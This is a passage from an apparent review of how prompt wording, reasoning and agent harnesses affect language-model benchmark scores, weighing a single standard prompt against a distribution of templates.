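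Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness, because robustness improves as models master a task. The argument is weaker for a new benchmark that models have not mastered, where, based on their results, consistency is likely to be low. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to consistency on easy tasks. On the reading test BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the examples and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracy differed by one point. The study included no closed models. Its configurations also varied the temperature and the solved examples, so the inconsistency doesn't all come from wording.

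Reasoning did little to protect models from damaged text. Romanou and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The most useful evidence for current evaluators would be a score distribution over a large template pool for a leading reasoning model at full reasoning effort, but none of these studies measured one.

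The choice of harness affects agents' scores more than template wording affects scores on MMLU. Messing estimates that the interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times the 0.7 points for templates on MMLU. Harnesses also differ in the tools they provide, so this effect is not purely due to the prompt.

Run noise can make agents look less sensitive to wording than they are. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording prompts had a smaller effect on a judge inside an agent harness than on the same judge called directly. Inside the harness, the judge's verdicts differed so often between runs of the same prompt that there was less agreement for rewording to reduce.

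### A distribution or a standard prompt?

Using one standard prompt is easiest to justify when the models are capable and the template states the answer format clearly. Suppose two models' mean scores differ by 2 points, and each model's scores vary across templates with a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a correlation of 0.2 between the models. A single shared template would rank the weaker model first only about 1% of the time, compared with 30% if the standard deviation were 3 points. With the smaller standard deviation, more templates would add little, and the evaluator could spend the money on more questions instead.

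A fixed prompt also makes results comparable from year to year and avoids arguments about which templates belong in the pool. It should give the model room to reason and be paired with a scoring program that accepts equivalent answers, as the one for MATH does.

Developers can exploit a standard by tuning their models to it, or by trying many variants and publishing the best result. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting 27 variants of a model, the number that Meta reportedly tested before releasing Llama 4. If one judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, the expected gain would be 56 points on the site's Elo rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce it to 32. With as many comparisons per model as the site typically has at launch, he projects a gain of 41 points with one judge and one prompt, and 7 points with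 the average. The single-judge gain stays high because more comparisons don't remove the error from relying on one judge and one prompt.

A distribution of scores is more useful than the score from one standard prompt when the evaluator can't control how people will word their requests, or when the claim is specifically about poor prompts. A company that promises the public acceptable performance needs a low quantile, which a standard prompt can't provide. A distribution is also more useful for small models and difficult benchmarks, where template effects are often larger.

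An evaluator needs results from several templates to know whether a single one is enough. A small spread for one model doesn't show that another model's spread will also be small. Paraphrases that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points lowered GPT-5's by as much as 5.7.
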